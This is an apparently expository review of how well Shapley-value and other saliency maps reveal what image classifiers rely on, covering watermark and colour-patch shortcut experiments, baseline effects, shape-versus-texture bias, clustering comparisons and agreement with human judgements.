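Interactions between regions can distinguish the fur classifier from the outline classifier. When the other two quarters are hidden, the interaction of any two quarters is −6 for the fur classifier, because they supply the same evidence, and 0 for the outline classifier. When the other two are visible, it is 0 for fur and 6 for the outline. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2021) averages such interactions over contexts of a fixed size, using grids of 32 by 32 squares.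 It finds that interactions in small contexts mostly reflect local edges, colours and textures. Networks that had to tell complete bird heads from partial ones had stronger interactions in large contexts than networks that only had to detect a head. But networks can also encode a large texture, such as the sea, in large contexts, so interactions are only a hint about which cue matters.

MorphoSHAP labels image regions by shape, and Prabhakaran and colleagues report that the network assigning these labels is right 99.6% of the time on clean, isolated shapes. But when the program hides a "small circle", it also hides the circle's colour and texture, so a high score for that region does not mean that the classifier responds to roundness.

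### A watermark that only some classifiers used

A region may also get a high score mainly because it stands out visually. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a pale translucent watermark near the top of some of the images. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images have the watermark, so it is a useful clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of the images in each class have it, so it carries no information about the class. The third version has no watermarks.

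For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, combining five ways of splitting the data with five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by the chance, in percent, that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph:

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
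| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks do best when the watermark goes with the class and lose 13 points when it doesn't. The balanced networks do about equally well on all three sets. So only the confounded networks learned to use the watermark as a clue to the class.

The researchers then made a version with and a version without the watermark of every test photograph. They computed maps with Gradient SHAP and four other pixel-level methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, an early method that projects a network's activations back onto the image. For each map, they divided the average absolute credit of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means that these pixels get no more credit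 than others. These are the averages over cats and dogs for Gradient SHAP and for two comparisons that never use a classifier:

| Map | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP, confounded networks | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP, balanced networks | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Gradient SHAP, networks trained without watermarks | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Brightness of the image itself | 1.40 | 0.98 |

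The watermark covers 12% of the image but receives about 22% of all credit in the confounded networks and 20% in the balanced ones. It receives even more in the networks trained without watermarks. Only the confounded networks lose accuracy when the watermark no longer correlates with the class, but an auditor who saw only the maps would probably conclude that all three groups rely on it.

Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation between maps that one factor explains. Across all three groups of networks, the presence of a watermark explains 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Between the confounded and balanced networks alone, the difference in training explains 2% to 3%. R² exaggerates the contrast because it depends on squared differences. For Gradient SHAP in these two groups, the watermark's presence raises the measure by 0.68 on average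 and confounded training raises it by 0.12, a ratio of about 6 to 1, but the R² values are 68% and 2%. Confounded training does raise the measure, as expected, but by too little to identify the networks that use the watermark as a clue.

### Visual prominence or the baseline?

Clark and colleagues conclude that a region's visual prominence determines how much credit it gets far more than what the networks have learned does. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is good evidence for this, at least for the maps they tested.

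The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence because they probably reacted to the watermark. Their performance falls from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the images in each class have a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the marked images show dogs. The second drop suggests that the watermark lowered their "dog" scores on average. If so, a faithful map should assign the watermark some importance, even though these networks never learned to associate it with a class.

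Some of the credit the watermark gets in the balanced networks may also be faithful, because a network can use watermark pixels to work out what lies beneath them. Pixels used this way are suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and many other methods give substantial credit to such variables. Clark and colleagues considered this explanation but think it accounts for little, because the watermark gets no more credit in the balanced networks than in the other two groups.

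However, their measure cannot separate these uses because it ignores the sign of the credit. Suppose the watermark's pixels have 3 units of positive and 3 units of negative credit in one network, and 6 units of positive credit in another. The measure is 6 for both. If the watermark were one region whose value was the sum of its pixels' credit, that value would be 0 in the first network and 6 in the second.

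Despite the similarity to the edge filter, a further experiment in the watermark study suggests that edges are not why Gradient SHAP highlights the watermark. The filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, so it responds strongly to the outlines of the logo and letters. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues had already found that such a filter could beat nearly all methods on some tasks. In the watermark study, the researchers reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained the networks again. The pictures were the same, the networks performed about as well as before, and the edge filter still highlighted the watermark. Yet Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less credit than the same area without a watermark.

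The baseline can explain this reversal. Clark and colleagues kept it at zero, which is black in the original encoding and white in the reversed one. As with the dog's black nose, pixels close to the baseline's colour tend to get little credit, so a pale watermark gets more credit with a black baseline than with a white one.

This explanation is more specific than visual prominence and easier to act on, since a user can choose another baseline. It doesn't cover every method, though. LRP-ε also reversed, but LRP-αβ and deconvolution highlighted the watermark in both encodings, so edges may matter more for those two methods.

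Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) described a related fault in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to all input values without affecting the model, and many methods produced different maps. Shapley values avoid this fault if the baseline shifts with the image. A program should therefore define its baseline as a colour, such as mid-grey, rather than the number zero.

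Clark and colleagues used one fairly small type of network and each method's default settings. They did not test region-level Shapley values, so their results may not apply to maps made by hiding whole regions. A black baseline could favour bright regions in those maps too. But a region-level map shows each region's total effect and its sign, which could distinguish the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

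A direct test would treat the watermark as a player. In coalitions without it, the program would show the original photograph underneath instead of a grey patch. The watermark's Shapley value for the "dog" score should then be clearly positive in the confounded networks and close to zero in the balanced ones. If it didn't follow this pattern, the problem would be more fundamental than the choice of baseline.

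### Brighter and darker images

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire images. They converted 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles to hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened a quarter. In the baseline version, every image had the same distribution of lightness.

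The confounded networks again learned the shortcut. They scored 96.8 on confounded test images, 87.0 on images with normal lightness and 64.3 on balanced images. The other two groups scored between 87.5 and 89.8 on all three sets.

This time the researchers measured how much of the credit went to lightness rather than hue and saturation. With every method except deconvolution, brightening an image raised the lightness credit and darkening it lowered the credit, in all three groups of networks. A map that followed the learned shortcut should give lightness more credit after either change, because a dark image suggests an animal and a bright one suggests a vehicle. Only deconvolution did this in the confounded networks, and it showed no noticeable difference in the other networks.

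A zero baseline would produce the pattern in Gradient SHAP, since darkening an image brings its lightness values closer to zero. The experiment also points to a limit of all region maps. If a classifier responds to the average lightness of a photograph, the evidence lies everywhere in the picture. A region map would spread the credit over the whole picture, and a viewer might mistake that for noise.

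### Artefacts with different visibility

Zhou and colleagues found a more favourable result for Gradient SHAP. They altered bird photographs and reassigned the labels so that a network had to use the alterations to classify the images accurately. The five alterations were blurring the outer part, darkening the centre, shifting the hue in a stripe, adding noise in a stripe, and adding a watermark. In networks with over 95% accuracy, nearly all of the credit should lie in the area where the alteration can occur. Gradient SHAP put 69% of the credit there on average, the best result among five methods. However, that area covered 40% of the image, so an evenly spread map would already reach 40%.

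For watermarks, the credit Gradient SHAP assigned also tracked what the network had learned. The watermark's share of the credit rose during training as the network became more accurate. It fell when Zhou and colleagues made the original labels useful again, which let the network use the bird. These trends are hard to explain if credit depends only on how much a watermark stands out.

The baseline may partly explain the better result. Zhou and colleagues used their whole test set, which contains images with and without the watermark, whereas Clark and colleagues used zeros. The networks and measures also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the baseline made the difference.

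But Gradient SHAP also gave the watermark more credit when its letters were larger and easier to see, although the networks relied on it at every size. Zhou and colleagues point out that auditors need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see. For blur, brightness, hue and noise, the credit showed no clear trend with either accuracy or visibility. The watermark results therefore give little reason to expect that Gradient SHAP would reveal reliance on lighting or colour.

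The maps also highlighted the watermark's corner more reliably in images that had the watermark than in images that lacked it. A network may label an image as one species because the watermark is missing. Covering the empty corner with grey would hardly reveal this, because the watermark is absent both before and after.

### Do classifiers rely on texture?

A bright patch on a cat in a saliency map doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the animal's fur or its shape. For several years, the usual answer was fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave this picture a 63.9% probability of showing an Indian elephant, and no cat was among its top three labels. People mostly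 go by shape in such cases. When the researchers trained the same type of network on restyled photographs, it also learned to use shape.

Whether image classifiers are biased toward shape or texture depends on the test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted the images and procedure to resemble experiments with children, and found that the networks were biased toward shape over texture.

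*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the original test. The transferred texture brings colours and bits of outline with it. It fills the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also object to the design as a whole, because a network may prefer one cue when cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

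They therefore weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the squares. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear. To reduce texture, they use a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. To remove colour, they convert the image to grey tones. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. These are the accuracies as percentages of the accuracy on the original photographs:

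| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

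Shuffling that breaks up local shapes harms every network most, and reducing texture harms them much less. The two ResNet-50 rows also show that training matters a great deal, even with the same architecture.

However, the alterations are not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares. The gap between 79.5% and 27.6% for the basic ResNet-50 therefore exaggerates the difference in reliance. A check that weakened two cues at once still supports the conclusion, since accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

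The features a classifier relies on also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained for different fields relied most on local shape for everyday photographs, on colour for medical images, and on texture for aerial and satellite images.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) argue in *Err on the Side of Texture* that texture still drives many decisions on real photographs. They first recorded which objects a network identifies in pictures of pure texture. They then found that accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the typical texture of their class and photographs with another texture. Among natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify, over 90% had a texture not typical of their true class.

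These numbers probably overstate the effect. Hoak and colleagues identify the texture in a photograph by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its outputs for pure textures. If the network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, this method will tend to assign it a texture that the network associates with honeycombs. The method therefore partly creates the link between wrong labels and untypical textures. Human judges choosing among four textures agreed with the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So the textures are often present in the photographs, but only changing them would show whether they caused the errors.

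### Finding out which cue matters in a region

The alterations that Burgert and colleagues apply to whole images can supply what a Shapley map lacks. The program keeps the same regions and the same class, but uses an altered copy of the photograph as the baseline. If the copy has smoothed texture, "hiding" a region means smoothing its texture and leaving the rest of its content in place. By the efficiency axiom, the scores then add up to the total effect of texture:

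$$\sum_i\phi_i^{\text{texture}}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{smooth}})$$

Here *f* is the class score, *x* is the photograph and *x*<sub>smooth</sub> is its smoothed copy. A blurred image is a poor baseline for an ordinary map because blurring preserves colour, such as the green of a lawn. It suits this map, which should show only the contribution of the texture that smoothing removes.

Such a map would distinguish the two cat classifiers. If smoothing removes the fur completely, each quarter gets 1.5 for the classifier that uses fur and 0 for the one that uses the outline.

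Real classifiers will usually respond to a mixture of cues. For the dog on the lawn, the four maps might look like this:

| Baseline | Head | Body | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, as in an ordinary map | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 7.0 |
| Photograph with smoothed texture | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Photograph in grey tones | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Photograph with small squares shuffled inside each region | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

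With these numbers, the head would matter mainly for its local shapes and the grass for its texture and colour. The last three rows need not add up to the first, because the cues overlap and an altered region still contains more information than a grey patch.

The results depend on the quality of the alterations. A filter that leaves half of the texture will understate the importance of texture, and shuffling squares may lower the score because it creates false edges. Burgert and colleagues use two alterations for each cue, such as Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter. An auditor could do the same and trust only the differences that appear with both. Shuffling the squares in a region the classifier ignores would also show how much the false edges alone lower the score.

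### Maps of restyled images

Researchers have compared saliency maps of restyled photographs, but with gradient methods rather than Shapley values. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. They trained one network to associate each photograph with a typical silhouette of its object, and trained others with standard methods. When they restyled a few example images, the standard networks' maps moved to scattered local details, while the silhouette network's map stayed on the object's contours.

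This fits the networks' behaviour on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, where the silhouette network was the only one in the comparison to choose the shape more than half the time. The maps for the same picture also differed between networks, whereas an edge filter would produce the same map for every network. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no measurement of how much each map changed.

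*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) also uses SmoothGrad for its maps. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compares networks rather than styles. Networks trained on photographs with smoothed texture had wider saliency maps than ordinarily trained networks, and the paper takes the ordinary networks' narrower maps as a sign of attention to texture. That reading is doubtful given the results of Burgert and colleagues, since a network that recognises a dog by the shape of its eye would also have a narrow map.

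No study appears to have computed region-level Shapley maps of the same photographs before and after changing their texture or artistic style, so it is unknown how well the maps track a classifier's response to these changes. Simple examples do show what could go wrong.

A map can misleadingly stay the same when the label and the evidence for it change. Suppose the classifier that uses fur is given the cat with elephant skin and outputs a logit of 6 for "elephant". If the program explains the predicted label each time, it highlights the cat in both pictures. If it explains "cat" both times, the maps would show the credit falling from 6 to 0.

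The opposite can happen when style transfer covers the whole picture. If the elephant skin on the cat or in the background is enough by itself for a logit of 6, the two regions get 3 each. Half of the credit for the predicted label has moved to the background, although the classifier still relies on texture as before. Retexturing only the object avoids this. New styles also tend to make regions lighter or darker, which can change the map through the baseline alone, so an auditor should match each region's average colour to the original before comparing the maps.

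## Do the highlighted regions match clusters found in the image or the network?

In work on saliency maps, clustering can mean grouping the pixels of an image, a network's internal activations, or the maps of many images, so a match with a Shapley map means something different in each case.

Pixel clustering methods such as SLIC group pixels using only colour and position. If the high-scoring regions coincide with a pixel cluster, they cover a visually uniform area, such as a dark dog on a lawn. The clusters would be the same for every classifier, so the match is weak evidence about the classifier being explained.

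Activation clustering groups parts of an image that a network responds to similarly. A match between these clusters and the highlighted regions would show that the saliency map highlights content the network distinguishes from the rest of the image, but the network may still not use that content for the chosen class.

Clustering saliency maps groups images whose maps look alike. Because the clusters are computed from the maps, they can't independently confirm that the maps show the regions the classifier uses. They only show that similar attribution patterns recur across images.

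### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a 7 by 7 grid divides a photograph into 49 squares, and a cluster covers 12 of them. Of the 10 squares with the highest Shapley values, 8 lie in the cluster. The intersection over union is then

$$\frac{8}{10+12-8}=0.57$$

Ten squares chosen at random would share 2.4 squares with the cluster on average and get about 0.13, so 0.57 is well above chance.

The overlap depends on how many squares count as highlighted. If only the top 5 count and all of them lie in the cluster, the overlap is 5/12, or 0.42. If the top 20 count and include the whole cluster, it is 12/20, or 0.60. The larger selection scores higher even though 8 of its squares lie outside the cluster, so it is useful to report the cluster's share of the credit as well. If the 12 squares, which make up 24% of the image, receive 60% of the positive credit, they get about two and a half times as much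 as they would from an even spread.

### When the match is built in

If the scored regions are themselves clusters, such as superpixels, some agreement is guaranteed. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so the map's borders always follow the superpixels' borders, even for an untrained network.

A saliency map can be more accurate even if it matches the image's clusters less closely. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only by its eye, which covers 1% of the image, and SLIC puts the whole head, 10% of the image, into one superpixel. The Shapley map highlights the head, so its overlap is 1 with the superpixel but only 0.10 with the eye. A map made with small squares might instead highlight a patch around the eye that covers 2% of the image. This lowers the overlap with the superpixel to 0.20 and raises the overlap with the eye to 0.50.

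*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) reports this effect in CONE-SHAP, a Shapley-based method that builds its concepts from SLIC superpixels. The method's maps looked more like a SLIC segmentation than like the network's internal representation. In the map for a photograph of two dogs, the dogs weren't visible. This is a judgement from a few pictures, but it fits the arithmetic above.

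Researchers can check for built-in agreement by keeping the regions and shuffling their scores. If the shuffled maps overlap with the clusters almost as much as the real one does, the match comes from the regions themselves. Scoring a fixed grid and comparing it with the clusters afterwards avoids most of the problem.

### How tightly the top regions group together

High-scoring regions can also form groups simply because they lie close together. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* measures this for its photograph of a brown bear with the silhouette score. For each selected region, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The region's score is

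$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all selected regions. A region that is 20 pixels from its own group and 80 pixels from the next one scores 0.75.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* sorted the ten regions with the highest Shapley values into three groups, and these regions also reached 0.75. The paper's own selection method, which avoids picking regions whose Shapley values come from synergies with each other, reached 0.58. The total Shapley value of its ten regions was 27% lower, but the synergies between them were 67% lower.

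The tight grouping therefore comes partly from cutting one useful area, the bear's shoulders, into many pieces that share credit, and it does not show that the network treats the shoulders as a unit. The scores also use the best of eight possible numbers of groups, and picking the best would raise the scores of randomly placed regions too. Comparing the 0.75 score with those of random sets of ten regions on the bear would show how unusual it is.

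### Activation clusters in photographs of birds

In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024), Boubekki, Fadel and Mair look for clusters inside the network. For each position in an image, they join the activations from several layers into one list, rescaled so that layers with many channels don't dominate. Positions with similar lists form a cluster.

To get clusters with the same meaning in every photograph, they pooled a ResNet-18's activations for all the bird training images in STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They sorted the positions into ten clusters using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They then used a nearest-neighbour rule to assign positions in new images to these clusters.

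In the examples shown, two of the clusters cover the background. Cluster 8 contains heads, eyes, tails and long feathers, which look different but are all typical of birds. It also contains a watermark. The researchers treat Cluster 8 as relevant to the class because of what they saw in it, but they did not hide it to check whether the "bird" score fell.

They then measured how much credit five saliency methods gave to each cluster in the test images. None of the five computes Shapley values. The closest relative is RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the class score. XRAI averages pixel scores over segments that follow the image's edges. These are the average scores:

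| Method | Cluster 8, correct label | Other clusters, correct label | Cluster 8, wrong label | Other clusters, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.413 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.328 | 0.182 | 0.312 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.367 | 0.428 | 0.375 | 0.436 |
| RISE | 0.535 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| XRAI | 0.544 | 0.358 | 0.533 | 0.377 |

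Layer-wise relevance propagation and XRAI clearly favour Cluster 8. Integrated Gradients hardly distinguishes it from the rest, and Grad-CAM++ gives it less weight than the others and ranks Cluster 10 first. All five methods were applied to the same network, so at least some of these maps must poorly reflect what the network uses, unless Cluster 8 matters less than it seems to.

RISE is the only method that ranks Cluster 8 first when the network is right and another cluster first when it is wrong. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that only RISE matches the network's predictions. That seems too strict on the other methods, because a network can use a bird's head and still misclassify the bird, in which case a faithful map should still highlight the head.

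The comparison between XRAI and Integrated Gradients is more informative because XRAI normally starts from Integrated Gradients. Its stronger preference for Cluster 8 may therefore come largely from averaging over segments. This is consistent with the results of a deletion test that hides the least important parts first, so higher scores are better. Averaging the scores of layer-wise relevance propagation over activation clusters, which come from the network, raised its result from 25.1 to 61.3. Averaging them over SLIC superpixels, which are computed from the image alone, raised it to 69.3.

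### What activation clusters leave out

Activation clusters depend on the network, but also on which layers are used and how many clusters are chosen. Clusters from only the shallowest layer closely follow the edges in the image. In a photograph of a person next to a car, the person shared a cluster with the wheels when the deeper layers were divided into five clusters, but had her own when they were divided into ten. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the network ranks her below the wheels because STL-10 has no class for people. This is plausible, but a saliency map that highlights only her would match a cluster when there are ten and not when there are five.

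A more basic limit is that activation clusters are not tied to any particular class. As *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction* points out, retraining only the final classifying layer leaves them unchanged. The Shapley map, however, could change completely. The clusters are also the same whether the map explains "dog" or "duck".

The same paper gives some evidence that networks hold information they don't use. The researchers trained a separate program to predict each image's label using only the proportion of the image that each activation cluster covers. On photographs of 200 bird species, this program was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet-50 that supplied the activations. The network's final layer evidently didn't use some of the information in the clusters. A Shapley map that gives little credit to an informative cluster may therefore be correct.

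### The planted colour patch

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, planted a cue so they knew what the network would learn. They trained a small network on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images. In 90% of cases, they added an 8 by 8 pixel patch at a random position, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network classified 96.5% of such test images correctly but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had clearly come to depend on the patch.

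Their clusters consist of whole images rather than parts of an image. At each of four layers, *k*-means groups the images by their activations, and the sequence of groups an image passes through is its cluster path. Almost all of about 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| B | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
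| C | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

At least 50 of the 52 cats on path A must have had a blue patch, so the grouping depends on the patch rather than the animal.

Saliency maps highlighted the same cue. On a cat with a red patch and a dog with a blue one, Gradient SHAP and three other gradient-based methods put nearly all the credit on the patch. A path doesn't mark any region, so no one can calculate an overlap. The agreement is only that a person can recognise the patch in both results.

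The experiment only partly tests whether Gradient SHAP highlights a patch that is visible but unused. It includes a dog with a green patch and a cat with a cyan one, and neither colour was linked to either class. In both pictures the credit was scattered and the patch got little of it, which suggests that Gradient SHAP does not highlight every coloured square. But these are only two pictures, and changing the patch's colour also changes its contrast and its distance from the baseline.

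A full control would use the same red and blue patches but train a second network on images where the colours are random. The patches would look the same but be useless to that network. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment had such a control, and Gradient SHAP barely distinguished the two kinds of network.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also knew about the patch, which an auditor wouldn't. They chose three groups for the last layer because trials kept showing a third one that didn't fit the colour rule. An auditor would have found it harder to choose the number of groups and to name what the members of each group had in common.

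### Grouping the maps of many images

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of clustering saliency maps. Its method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a map for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks all maps to the same size. It then links each map to the most similar ones and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. SpRAy clusters maps instead of photographs because similar photographs would be grouped together even if the classifier didn't use what they had in common.

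SpRAy sorted the maps of horse photographs into four groups for an older type of classifier that did not use a deep network. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and the remaining two highlighted a photographer's source tag, which appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the label changed to "horse".

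The tag formed two groups only because some photographs were upright and others wide, which put it in different places on the resized maps. Separate clusters of maps therefore need not correspond to different kinds of evidence. Shapley maps on a fixed grid would split in the same way whenever a cue's position varies between images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a follow-up from the same year, automates part of the search by scoring how clearly the groups separate, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first.

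A network may also rely on a feature that doesn't form a cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on sets of 1,000 images with a known shortcut, using a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. SpRAy worked well on simple synthetic images in which the shortcut was background brightness. In another set, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one. The network relied on the watermark so heavily that its accuracy was close to chance on balanced test images. Yet of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy assigned to the bold group, only 6 belonged there.

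The maps sometimes grouped by a feature other than the intended shortcut. In a hair-colour task, they grouped by background colour instead of the person's gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample. If so, SpRAy may have found an unplanned shortcut, but only changing the backgrounds could confirm this. Delzer and Bender also had to outline most clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups.

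### What agreement between two methods can establish

Agreement between a saliency map and an activation clustering is strong evidence that the network uses a patch only if the two rarely agree on patches it doesn't use. Suppose both highlight a patch 80% of the time when the network uses it, and 60% of the time when the patch is conspicuous but unused. If an auditor initially considers the two cases equally likely, agreement should raise the probability that the network uses the patch from 50% to only 57%. If the methods agreed on unused patches just 5% of the time, the probability would rise to 94%.

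An auditor needs the 60% and the 5%, which can only be measured on networks that are given images with the patch but don't use it. A second method adds even less when it shares components with the first. Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, both use gradients and a baseline, so a bad baseline can distort the results of both in the same way.

Agreement can still help rule out some errors. If a region stands out in both a Shapley map and a clustering made without that map, its prominence in the map is unlikely to be due to sampling noise. Agreement also gives the auditor a specific region to test. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the network may represent a region distinctly without using it to classify the image, or may use only a small part of a large cluster.

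The comparison is more informative with two networks that were trained differently. If each network's Shapley map matches its own activation clusters better than the other network's, the structure of the photograph can't be the only reason for the match. Even then, only changing a region can show whether the network uses it for its prediction.

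## Do the highlighted regions match what people judge relevant?

Most people find a saliency map of a dog photograph convincing if it highlights the dog. That makes the map plausible, but it is faithful only if the classifier uses the dog too. Researchers compare maps with human judgement in four ways, and each supports a different conclusion:

| What people do | What a good result shows | What remains open |
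|---|---|---|
| Outline the object | The credit lies on the object | Whether the classifier uses the object |
| Mark or look at the regions they need | People and the map pick similar regions | Whether the classifier needs the same regions as people |
| Rate maps or choose between them | People find the map clear or convincing | Whether they would notice a wrong map |
| Study maps, then predict the classifier's output | The maps helped people learn how the classifier behaves | Whether each region's score is correct |

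Only the prediction task checks people's answers against the classifier, so it comes closest to testing faithfulness.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) list three possible causes of disagreement between people and a saliency map: the network may use unsuitable areas, the map may not show the areas the network used, or people may be wrong about which areas matter. Measuring the disagreement more precisely does not help distinguish these causes.

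### How agreement can favour the worse map

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 photographs of dogs on lawns. It uses only the dog in 80 of them and only the lawn in the other 20, where the dog is small or blurred. Each photograph has two maps, one that is perfectly faithful to the classifier and one from a segmentation program that outlines the dog without running the classifier.

| | Faithful map | Map that always marks the dog |
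|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the dog's outline | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Photographs where replacing the highlighted region changes the class score | 100 | 80 |
| Photographs where the map reveals reliance on the lawn | 20 | 0 |

The segmentation program's map agrees with people's judgments more than the faithful map does. The 20 cases where the program's map is wrong are the ones an auditor is looking for, and the faithful map scores lower on agreement because of those same cases.

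Outlines are a better reference when other evidence shows that the classifier uses the object. For example, if its class scores stay the same when the background changes, a map that assigns most of the credit to the background is probably wrong. The outline still does not show which part of the object the classifier uses.

### Measuring agreement with an outline

Rashid and colleagues avoid picking a threshold for intersection over union by calculating it for every possible share of the image, from the few highest-scoring pixels to the whole picture. They report the maximum and the average over all shares.

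The average depends heavily on the size of the object. Suppose the object covers a share *g* of the image and the map ranks all of its pixels above the background. When the highlighted share *q* is smaller than *g*, the overlap is *q*/*g*, and when it is larger, the overlap is *g*/*q*. The average is therefore

$$\int_0^g\frac{q}{g}\,dq+\int_g^1\frac{g}{q}\,dq=g\left(\frac12+\ln\frac1g\right)$$

A perfect ranking averages 0.17 when the object covers 5% of the image and 0.60 when it covers half. The average can still rank methods on the same photographs, but its absolute value means little. The maximum is always 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the object's size. But finding the threshold that gives the maximum requires the object's outline, which a user with a new photograph does not have.

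Both measures also penalise a map that correctly highlights only the dog's eye. If the dog covers 12 squares of a grid and the eye lies in one of them, this map has an overlap of 0.08, while a map that highlights the whole dog and 12 squares of lawn has an overlap of 0.50. Also reporting the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object helps, since this is 100% for the first map and 50% for the second.

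Agreement can also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four superpixel algorithms on biological images. The areas LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. They agreed least with the areas a person had marked when the algorithm was Quick-Shift, and most when it was Compact-Watershed. LIME's scores are not Shapley values, but a Shapley map made from superpixels also depends on the choice of algorithm.

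### The regions people choose themselves

An outline shows where the object is, which may differ from what people need to recognise it. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to select the superpixels that mattered for recognising the object in a photograph, then compared their choices with SHAP scores for the same superpixels from Inception, ResNet and VGG networks. The full collection covers 300 ImageNet photographs and 377 workers. The version of SHAP they describe passes differences in activation through the network instead of hiding regions, so the results may not carry over to region-level maps.

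For a photograph of women in kimonos, the workers' top superpixels covered the kimonos, while the networks' top superpixels also included faces and hands. Someone who treated the workers' choices as correct would count the faces and hands as errors.

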